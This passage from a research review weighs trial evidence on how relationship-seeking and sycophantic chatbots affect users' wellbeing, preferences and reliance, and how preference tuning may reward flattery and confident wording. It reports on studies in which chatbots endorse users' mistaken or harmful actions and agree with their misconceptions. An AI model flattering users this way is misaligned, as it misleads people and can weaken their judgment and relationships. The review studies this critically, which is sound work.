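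### Wellbeing after a month

Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection into an emotional health score and a social health score, and detected no effect of relationship-seeking on either. In the first version of the paper, the difference was −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.10 to 0.06) and +0.05 for social health (−0.04 to 0.13). A loss of much more than a tenth of a standard deviation is therefore unlikely, at least from a few minutes of use a day for a month. *How AI and human behaviors shape psychosocial effects of chatbot use*, a four-week trial of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, also found no significant effect of the kinds of chatbot and conversation that people were assigned.

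People felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, by about 3 points out of 100. This difference shrank over the month and did not appear in the wellbeing scores.

The topic of conversation had a small effect on emotional health. People who talked about emotional matters ended the month with worse emotional health than people who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations in the revised version of the paper and 0.09 in the first. A difference of 0.06 would put the average person in the emotional group at about the 48th percentile of the political group. That is too small to notice in an individual patient, but it could matter across millions of users if it were real and lasting.

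It is also unclear which group changed. Compared with people who had only one session, the emotional group was no worse off, and the political group was better off, by 0.09 standard deviations in the revised version and 0.16 in the first. Kirk and colleagues infer that emotional conversations with AI may replace something more beneficial without directly causing harm. But this inference depends on comparing the month-long and single-session groups, and they did not randomly assign people between the two. It would also be surprising if daily conversations about UK policy reliably improved people's mood.

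The month of use had a clearer effect on what people believed. On a scale from tool to friend, relationship-seeking moved people's view of their chatbot about 14 points towards friend, although on average they still saw it as a tool. It also raised their belief that AI systems really are conscious by about 5 points. These measures don't show whether the shifts harm anyone.

### From first-session ratings to preference tuning

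Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking. Their evidence is good for engagingness. They randomly assigned the trait, asked the same question throughout, and found that first-session ratings overstated the later advantage by about 7 points.

By the covariance formula in the first section, the initial pressure that tuning exerts towards a trait is proportional to how much more reward replies earn with the trait than without it. If the reward is engagingness, replacing first-day ratings with twentieth-day ratings cuts that difference from 11 points to 4. The pressure towards relationship-seeking falls by 62% but keeps the same direction, so a developer who waited four weeks for users' ratings would still favour the trait, only less strongly. The lead might have vanished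 or reversed in a longer trial. At the same rate of decline, it would have taken about 12 more sessions to disappear.

The question raters answer could matter more than when they answer it. In the trial, relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to ratings of helpfulness, even at the start. Asking raters which reply is more helpful might therefore create little pressure towards relationship-seeking, while counting hearts or asking which reply people enjoyed would create more. The trial's ratings are also not strictly preference comparisons, because each participant used only one chatbot. People may judge friendly and formal replies differently when they read them side by side.

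The trial used steering to make its chatbots relationship-seeking, so it can't show that preference tuning would have produced the same trait. Steering also applies a trait to all replies, whereas a tuned model can learn to show it where it gets the most reward, as the therapy chatbots did with susceptible simulated users. A chatbot tuned to befriend people when they sound lonely could affect those people more than a steered one would, while having almost no effect on the average user.

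To connect relationship-seeking with commercial training, Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score the replies for the trait. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. Preference tuning that favoured the trait could explain the rise, but so could companies deciding that friendly chatbots sell better and writing friendliness into their specifications, or new models learning the style from text that older chatbots had written. The Oxford Internet Institute says AI companies increasingly design their chatbots to be warm and friendly, which would make at least part of the trend deliberate. Comparing each model before and after preference tuning would help separate these causes, but outsiders can do that only where a developer releases both versions.

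Participants also couldn't switch chatbots. They were paid to talk to the one they had been given, which may be why those with formal chatbots stayed long enough to warm to them. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether formal chatbots would keep real users. Outside the trial, a person who finds a new chatbot cold can switch to a friendlier one, and will then never reach the twentieth session, by which the difference between them has mostly gone.

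## Companion and general chatbots: other studies of wellbeing over weeks

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no detectable effect on wellbeing. Other randomised trials have compared voice with text, personal topics with impersonal ones, and using a chatbot with playing word games, keeping a diary or talking to strangers. Most found little or no effect on loneliness and mood. In studies where people chose how much to chat, heavy users tended to be lonelier and less happy, but it is much harder to establish whether the chatbot was the cause.

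### Three modes and three topics

OpenAI and MIT ran the largest of these trials, reported in *How AI and human behaviors shape psychosocial effects of chatbot use*. For 28 days, 981 people spent at least five minutes a day with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (for example, compulsive) use.

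As the previous section mentioned, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. But people who chose to use ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, socialise less, and show more problematic use.

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it can't show whether a month with the chatbot was better or worse than a month without it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* that 1,911 people completed the opening survey, but the final analysis includes only 981. It excludes people who skipped surveys, missed too many daily sessions or sent too few messages, so those who disliked their chatbot enough to stop using it are mostly missing. If the people one condition suited least dropped out because of it, that condition would look better among those who stayed.

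### Why heavy users may do worse

The researchers assigned each participant to talk or type, but participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes. A person's circumstances can affect both how long she continues and how lonely she is.

Suppose that half the participants are having a hard month, with a loneliness score of 60 out of 100, and the others score 40. Of those having a hard month, 70% become heavy users, compared with 30% of the others. Even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone, the average scores are

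$$\text{heavy users: } 0.7\times 60+0.3\times 40=54,\qquad \text{light users: } 0.3\times 60+0.7\times 40=46$$

If heavy users started out 8 points lonelier than light users and the chatbot reduced each heavy user's loneliness by 3 points, they would still be 5 points lonelier. Comparing the two groups would then make a helpful chatbot look harmful.

Researchers can reduce this problem by adjusting for how lonely people were at the start, but this doesn't account for anything that happens later, such as a break-up in the second week that makes someone both lonelier and keener to talk. To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to run a trial in which they assign some people to use the chatbot more than others.

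Adjusting for the amount of use can also mislead. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, report that voice was associated with better wellbeing in the trial after controlling for time spent. Suppose voice is pleasant enough that contented people use it for twenty minutes a day, while only lonely people type for that long. Among people who spent twenty minutes a day, the voice users would then be more contented than the text users, and voice would look beneficial even if it had no effect.

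The same paper also examines ChatGPT use outside a trial. OpenAI used automated classifiers to look for signs such as affection or requests for support in more than 3 million conversations. It compared a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, a spoken version of ChatGPT, with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Power users' conversations contained more of these signs, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of them.

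OpenAI also received 4,076 survey responses from the two groups in November 2024. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. People chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on the website, while the voice feature had at first been available only on phones. The usage study is most useful as a warning about averages, because a trial that asks for five minutes a day may include few people who use a chatbot as intensively as OpenAI's power users.

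### A growing preference for AI support

Shi and colleagues returned to the OpenAI and MIT trial to see whether it had changed whom people wanted to talk to about personal issues. Participants chose AI, a human, both or neither at the beginning and end of the month.

| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI, start → end | Would choose a human, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
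| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Shi, Fang and colleagues' *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), a policy paper, uses the same figures to argue for regulating general chatbots as well as companion apps. Both papers describe the 981-person trial, so they count as one result. In that trial, the type of conversation had no significant effect on participants' loneliness or socialising. Their stated preferences changed within a month, with no detectable corresponding change in their measured wellbeing.

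Caution is warranted because the groups already differed at the start, when 31.6% of the personal group would choose AI compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the three groups were about the same size, chance would produce differences this large less than once in 200 trials. Perhaps the exclusions removed different kinds of people from each group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's starting preferences, which helps, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

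As in Kirk and colleagues' trial, wanting more of a chatbot isn't necessarily dependence, because people may have found it more helpful than they expected. At the end of the month, 72.3% of the personal group would still choose a human. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't track whom people actually turned to or how the shift affected their wellbeing over time.

Two shorter experiments in the first of these papers support the finding that exposure changes preferences. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with AI or a human stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to AI said they would choose AI in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

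People rated AI's support above a stranger's only if they had chosen AI. But when a language model rated the transcripts, it scored AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the person had wanted AI. Satisfaction ratings therefore partly reflect what users hoped for before they read a reply, which is another reason to be careful when comparing people who like their chatbot with people who don't.

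### Replika and word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app that offers users an artificial friend or partner, or to play word games such as Wordle. Both groups spent at least ten minutes a day on their task for 21 days, and 155 people finished.

The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, a measure that includes feelings of belonging and satisfaction with one's relationships. With 78 people in the chatbot group and 77 in the other, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It can rule out large effects but could easily have missed the small ones that other trials suggest.

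Replika users expressed a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Chatting may have made them keener to see people, or it may have left them wanting something it couldn't provide. The difference had disappeared by day 21, and some of it may be chance, since the researchers compared several measures at several times.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike also believed that it had done more good for their relationships, with a correlation of 0.71 on day 21. But seeing it as humanlike was not significantly related to their social health scores. Users' opinions of how a chatbot has affected them are therefore a poor substitute for measuring their wellbeing.

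*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes the trial as finding that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika four weeks later. This is evidence against the idea that companion apps are habit-forming for anyone who tries them. However, Wordle is unusually habit-forming, and people assigned to use Replika in a study may get less attached than people who seek out a companion.

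*Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, examines 36,027 conversational turns from 52 of the trial's Replika users. It finds no correlation between how much people liked the chatbot and their wellbeing. But this study also compares users rather than replies, and with 52 people it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.4 or stronger. It is reasonable evidence that satisfaction doesn't closely track wellbeing, but very weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

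### A stranger, a diary and a wellbeing app

404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia that divided 300 first-semester students into three groups. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, another messaged a supportive chatbot running on GPT-4o mini, and the third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about 2% in each of the other groups.

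The chatbot did no harm in this trial, but it did no better than writing a sentence in a diary. Students sent eight to ten messages a day whether their partner was the chatbot or a fellow student, so a difference in how much they texted is unlikely to explain the result. However, a fellow student can become a friend, and people with nobody else to text face a different choice from the one in the trial.

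Results were more favourable for Flourish, an app whose chatbot, Sunnie, suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment or going for a walk. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to receive the app or join a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, by 0.33 standard deviations. This means the average student with the app felt more positive than about 63% of those on the waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups but slightly faster with the app, and feelings of belonging improved. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

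These gains are plausible, and students used the app on 3.5 days a week when the researchers had asked for two. But the students on the waiting list were given no other activity, so the extra attention, or the expectation of feeling better, could account for some of the difference. The study tested about a dozen outcomes, and none of the differences in change over time would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests. Two of the authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. A third, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. The authors who collected the data declared no conflicts.

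De Freitas is also the lead author of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite his work with colleagues as evidence that companions can reduce loneliness and help people feel heard, and place it among short-term experiments and field studies. A short-term reduction in loneliness is a real benefit, especially for someone with nobody else to talk to. It doesn't conflict with the null result from Replika, since a chat can make people feel better that evening without changing how lonely they are three weeks later. Cachia and colleagues suspect that the app's encouragement to connect with other people contributed to the longer-lasting improvement in their trial.

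### A year with Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues followed people for much longer than any of these trials did. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Both surveys measured wellbeing, how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they disclosed about themselves.

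People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and those who used them intensively a year later had lower wellbeing at that time, even after adjustment for their initial wellbeing. The researchers multiplied these two associations to get an indirect effect, which was −0.03 for intensity of use. Initial use one standard deviation higher was therefore associated, through continued use, with wellbeing 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Initial use had no significant direct association with later wellbeing.

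Heavier users at follow-up also spent less time with other people in person (a coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing (0.14). The product is

$$-0.17\times 0.14\approx -0.02$$

which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign that chatbots displace human company. But they measured later chatbot use, in-person contact and later wellbeing in the same survey. Someone whose closest friend moves away in the tenth month may see fewer people, feel worse and chat more with Character.AI, and the statistics would look the same.

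The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. At the start, those who later returned had been less happy and had used the chatbots less intensively than those who didn't. The researchers corrected only for the differences they could observe.

In another University of British Columbia study, researchers surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year, which helps show whether changes in chatbot use came before or after changes in emotional isolation. An increase in chatbot use predicted slightly more isolation later, and an increase in isolation predicted slightly more chatbot use, according to 404 Media. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, said the pattern suggested a feedback loop but warned that other changes in people's lives could be driving both.

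*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) uses social media posts to follow companion users over time in quasi-experiments, in which researchers try to construct a fair comparison without assigning anyone to a group. Following the same people can remove the effect of differences that stay constant, such as a lifelong tendency to feel lonely, but it can't by itself remove the effect of a bereavement that leads someone both to download a companion app and to write sadder posts. Public posts are also only a rough measure of how people feel.

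### How relief can accompany a long-term cost

*Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) notes that AI companions can relieve loneliness in the moment, but heavy, dependent use can displace human contact and make loneliness worse. The same person can experience both effects.

Suppose that a chat lowers a woman's loneliness by 3 points out of 100 until she goes to sleep. She used to spend that time phoning friends, and each missed call leaves her 0.1 points lonelier from then on. If her loneliness was originally L, then after n such evenings it is

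$$\text{before the chat: } L+0.1n,\qquad \text{after the chat: } L+0.1n-3$$

After 60 evenings, her loneliness is 6 points above its original level when she opens the app and still 3 points above it when she closes it. Yet every chat has made her feel better. If she gives a thumbs-up each evening, she is reporting that relief accurately, but the rating doesn't reflect the phone calls she missed. If the chats had replaced television instead of calls, she would get the same relief without the 0.1-point rise in loneliness each evening.

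The argument therefore depends on what people give up to chat, and there is little evidence on this. The year-long studies are consistent with displacement but can't separate it from the effects of a shrinking social life. In the Replika trial, social health did not fall relative to the word-game group, but ten minutes of chatting a day leaves plenty of time for friends. People who choose to chat for hours may give up more, but their reasons for chatting are also the hardest to separate from its effects.

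### The tuning stayed the same

None of these studies compared versions of the same chatbot with different tuning. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, all nine combinations of mode and topic used GPT-4o. If preference tuning had made the model worse for users' wellbeing, the harm could have affected every group, and comparing the groups would not have revealed it.

Trials that compare a chatbot with word games, a diary or a waiting list measure any effect of tuning together with the effects of everything else the chatbot does. If flattery made Replika users lonelier by 0.1 standard deviations and having a chatbot to talk to made them less lonely by the same amount, Guingrich and Graziano would have found no difference. A developer could then improve the product by removing the flattery, but the trial would not show this.

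A trial comparing two differently tuned versions of a chatbot would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, by the rule of thumb used in the first section. The OpenAI and MIT trial had 981 people in total, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit enough in a day.

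## Flattering advice over one session and three weeks

Two studies have given people flattering and franker versions of the same chatbot. One study lasted a single conversation and the other three weeks. Because both used written instructions to make the chatbot flattering, they can test whether people like sycophancy and how it affects them, but not whether preference tuning produces it. Evidence for that has to come from other sources, starting with the comparisons that developers train on.

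### Agreement in the preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested an existing suspicion that raters reward flattery, using 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and a statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

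The 2023 analysis didn't separate sycophancy from agreement with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) did, using hh-rlhf and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two chatbots' replies, and Community Alignment, which has comparisons from people in five countries. A language model judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement and scored each reply from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). When three of the paper's authors checked 299 replies, the model matched their majority view 92% of the time.

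| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

With ties excluded, raters chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. When the user made a correct factual claim, the gap was about 14 points in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The gap was then 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in hh-rlhf, while raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users judging answers to their own questions, so they may have cared more about being told they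 were right. But the datasets also differ in their questions, chatbots and instructions to raters.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple story in which raters generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. That is a fair reading, but a weak preference can still have a large effect after tuning. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 59% chance of winning corresponds to a difference in reward of

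$$\ln\frac{0.59}{0.41}\approx 0.364$$

If agreeable replies are otherwise like the rest, tuning multiplies their odds by $e^{0.364\eta}$. A chatbot that agreed with users in 30% of its replies before tuning would agree in 38% after tuning at η = 1 and 73% at η = 5. The increase is sycophancy only if the extra reward also applies when users are wrong. That could happen even if raters don't favour agreement with mistakes, because a reward model trained mostly on users who are right may learn to reward agreement in general.

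### From comparisons to a tuned chatbot

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The model scored a convincing sycophantic reply above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred corrections that explained the mistake, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

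The sycophantic replies in this test were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and weren't allowed to look anything up, so they probably chose wrong answers because they found them convincing rather than because they felt flattered.

Tuning against this preference model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly praised work that users said they liked and repeated their mistakes about who had written a poem. But when the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier Claude model, the selected replies repeated fewer such mistakes. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

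AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values for 20, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that would make an AI judge favour sycophantic replies. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with rubrics that emphasised the values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. Values chosen at random sometimes raised the rate of inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. The 2.95-point increase is modest given that the researchers selected the values to produce it, but they tested only one small model.

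The third link in the chain therefore has some experimental support, but the size of the effect in commercial chatbots is unknown. The April 2025 ChatGPT update suggests that the effect can be large, although OpenAI changed several things at once in that update.

### One conversation about a quarrel

Myra Cheng and colleagues published *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The chatbots did so 49% more often than people on average. The researchers used three sets of prompts:

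- On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the chatbots' rate was 48% higher.
- On posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the chatbots sided with the poster in 51% of cases where the forum had not.
- On statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as faking a former supervisor's signature, the chatbots endorsed 47%.

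The overall figure matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it probably refers to percentage points. It is also less informative than it seems. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose only posts where the forum had blamed the poster. According to the 2025 preprint, the chatbots had to choose between two verdicts on these posts, so one guessing at random would have sided with the poster half the time. The 51% figure alone therefore doesn't show whether the chatbots were flattering posters or judging poorly. For the other two sets, the rates exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action, which were most of a typical model's replies. The pattern still held when the researchers counted those replies in other ways.

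The experiments on people are more informative. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel where Reddit users had judged them wrong, then read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The preprint covered 1,604 people, and the published version added an experiment that varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply. The table shows how many points higher or lower people scored with the sycophantic replies, on a seven-point scale.

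| Measure | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied (801) | Own quarrel (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's quality about 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Believing that an AI had written the reply lowered people's opinion of it but did not make it less persuasive.

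This is good evidence that people approve of a chatbot that takes their side, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies, whereas the analysis of Claude users' thumbs ratings could only compare people with different requests. But the comparison in the live chat was extreme, because the researchers had instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The sycophantic chatbot may have made people surer of themselves, the critical one may have made them less sure, or both. Someone who prefers support to condemnation may still prefer a balanced answer to either. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

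It is also unclear whether people became less accurate in the live chat, where they discussed their own quarrels. The researchers had asked for ambiguous disputes, and nobody heard the other side. For the imagined quarrels, people's answers could at least be compared with Reddit users' judgments. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to trust and the intention to return after one session, so the experiments did not test dependence as the first section defines it.

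### Three weeks of advice

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer trial that added the missing neutral chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. All three chatbots used GPT-4o. The sycophantic one supported the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives, and the challenging one raised counterarguments. A second step removed any affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

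People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. About 84% completed every session.

Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did. They were also closer to being as willing to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family, with a gap 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

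The difference in satisfaction is 0.20 standard deviations, which puts the average person with the sycophantic chatbot at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. An individual would hardly notice such a change, and both groups were fairly satisfied. A three-week trial can't show whether the difference would grow or fade.

The result also needs replication because satisfaction was an exploratory measure, registered in advance but not one of the four primary outcomes. Of those four, only the preference for AI advice differed significantly from the neutral group. The other three were how well people felt understood by others, their intellectual humility and how favourably they rated themselves. The p-value for satisfaction (0.022) is adjusted for comparisons between groups, but not for the full list of exploratory outcomes. People felt better straight after talking to the sycophantic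 chatbot than after talking to either of the others, but their emotional wellbeing did not differ between the three styles.

The sycophantic chatbot may have made people less satisfied with their social lives, or the neutral one may have helped them see their friends' points of view and enjoy their company more. The no-chatbot group does little to show which happened, because its members answered only the first and last surveys, whereas the other groups reported on their social lives every week, and the main results include no satisfaction figure for it. The answer matters to someone deciding whether to use a flattering chatbot at all, but not to a developer choosing between these two.

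Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes human company seem worse by comparison. People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Statistically, this smaller gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But the researchers could not randomly assign how understood people felt, and a disappointing week with friends could make someone both less satisfied and more appreciative of the chatbot.

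They also tested whether the sycophantic chatbot turns people against whoever they are quarrelling with, which was another possible explanation. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. The measures differ from those in the *Science* study, but the result suggests that the critical chatbot caused part of the effect in that study.

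### Preferred now, less satisfied later

In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had short conversations with all three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, and the reported test statistic implies that about 25% and 20% chose the other two. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

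Together, the choice experiment and the three-week trial show the pattern that critics of preference tuning worry about. Suppose that a chatbot gives sycophantic replies with probability p and neutral ones otherwise. Let Δr be the extra reward for sycophancy and ΔL its effect on a later outcome. The covariance from the first section is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,L)=p(1-p)\,\Delta r\,\Delta L$$

The choice experiment suggests that Δr is positive, and the three-week trial suggests that ΔL is negative for social satisfaction. Their product is therefore negative, so tuning on people's choices would lower their social satisfaction.

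The likely size of the loss is small. Suppose that a chatbot is sycophantic in half of its replies and the neutral version came second in the choice experiment. By the Bradley-Terry formula, tuning at η = 1 would raise the sycophantic share from 50% to about 69%. If satisfaction falls in proportion, the loss is

$$0.186\times 0.19\approx 0.035$$

points on the seven-point scale. Even a change from entirely neutral to entirely sycophantic advice would cost only the 0.19 points seen in the trial.

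In this trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot continued to find it more helpful than the alternatives and felt increasingly understood by it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, by contrast, the appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots faded over the month. A developer who waited three weeks to ask users which chatbot they liked would still have chosen the sycophantic one, and would have had to ask them about their friends to discover the harm.

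### Whether people act on the advice

A chatbot's advice can affect someone's life only if they follow it. In the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, which was also more self-focused than the other versions' advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they may well have followed through. In that paper's trial, 2,302 UK adults had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, or about their hobbies if they were in the control group. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. Among those who had described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had.

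These are self-reports, and 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed advice, so some of the advice may have been as minor as trying a new recipe. The advice had no detectable lasting benefit. People who discussed a personal problem felt worse than the hobby group straight after the conversation, and by the follow-up the two groups did not differ in wellbeing.

The study did not test sycophancy, and because both groups talked to a chatbot, it can't show how either would have fared without one. It suggests that developers shouldn't treat users following a chatbot's advice as a sign that the advice helped. End-of-session mood ratings would also have been misleading, because they would have favoured talking about hobbies, which made no lasting difference.

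### Chatbots that know the user

Companies increasingly let chatbots use a person's profile or earlier conversations, which could make advice both more useful and more flattering. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing the user's profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Some earlier conversations had a similar effect even when they came from a different person, so the increase doesn't depend entirely on having information about the person asking.

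*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of personalised chatbots, analysed data from 992 participants who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had no personal information, another received summaries of earlier sessions, and a third had a profile based on a long questionnaire. Participants felt closer to their chatbot and found it more useful each day, but personalisation made no significant difference to either trend. It also didn't make them more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test of overreliance.

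Evidence is mixed on whether people follow personalised advice more readily. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, giving GPT-4o personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. In the DeepMind trial, both personalised groups were less receptive to advice than the control group after the first session. The version with a memory had no stored information at that point, so personal information can't explain its result. Akbulut and colleagues suspect the cause was the extra instructions on tailoring replies that both personalised versions were given.

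After five days, people in two of the three groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. The third group, whose chatbot used the questionnaire, did not show this decline, perhaps because its chatbot seemed more like a machine and less like a replacement for a friend. The decline resembles the shift towards AI advice in the three-week trial, but no group went without a chatbot, and discussing difficult relationships for five days might by itself make people warier of confiding in others.

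## Overreliance and loss of skill

A chatbot can leave a user worse off even if it doesn't flatter or befriend her, because she may accept a wrong answer or get a correct one that spares her the practice she needed. Preference tuning could contribute to both problems if raters reward confident wording and finished answers. But any useful tool can weaken the skill it replaces, so an experiment in which people do worse after using a chatbot doesn't show that its tuning caused the decline.

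### How raters treat hedged answers

When a chatbot is unsure of an answer, it can warn the user with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's". *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined how such wording affected choices in four datasets of preference comparisons. Raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text, and 8% less often than text that expressed certainty with a phrase such as "I'm 100% certain". They also slightly preferred plain text to text that expressed certainty.

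An open reward model trained on these datasets penalised hedges much more heavily than the raters did. For questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements of certainty 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a plain statement would beat a hedged one 99.7% of the time if each had the average score for its type. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the raters judged many kinds of text, while a question about a capital city rarely needs a hedged answer. But they suggest that a reward model can exaggerate raters' mild dislike of hedging.

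Tuned models showed the same tendency. When Zhou and colleagues asked versions of GPT-3 to state their confidence, the original model and a version trained on example answers hedged more often than they expressed certainty. The version that also had preference tuning did the opposite.

Raters may have had a good reason to mark hedged answers down. Across nine chatbots, hedged answers to multiple-choice questions were correct 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. If the same was true in the preference datasets, raters' apparent dislike of hedging was partly a dislike of wrong answers. To separate the two, researchers would have to show raters the same answer with and without the hedge. The models date from 2023, and newer reward models may treat hedges differently.

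### How people respond to confidence

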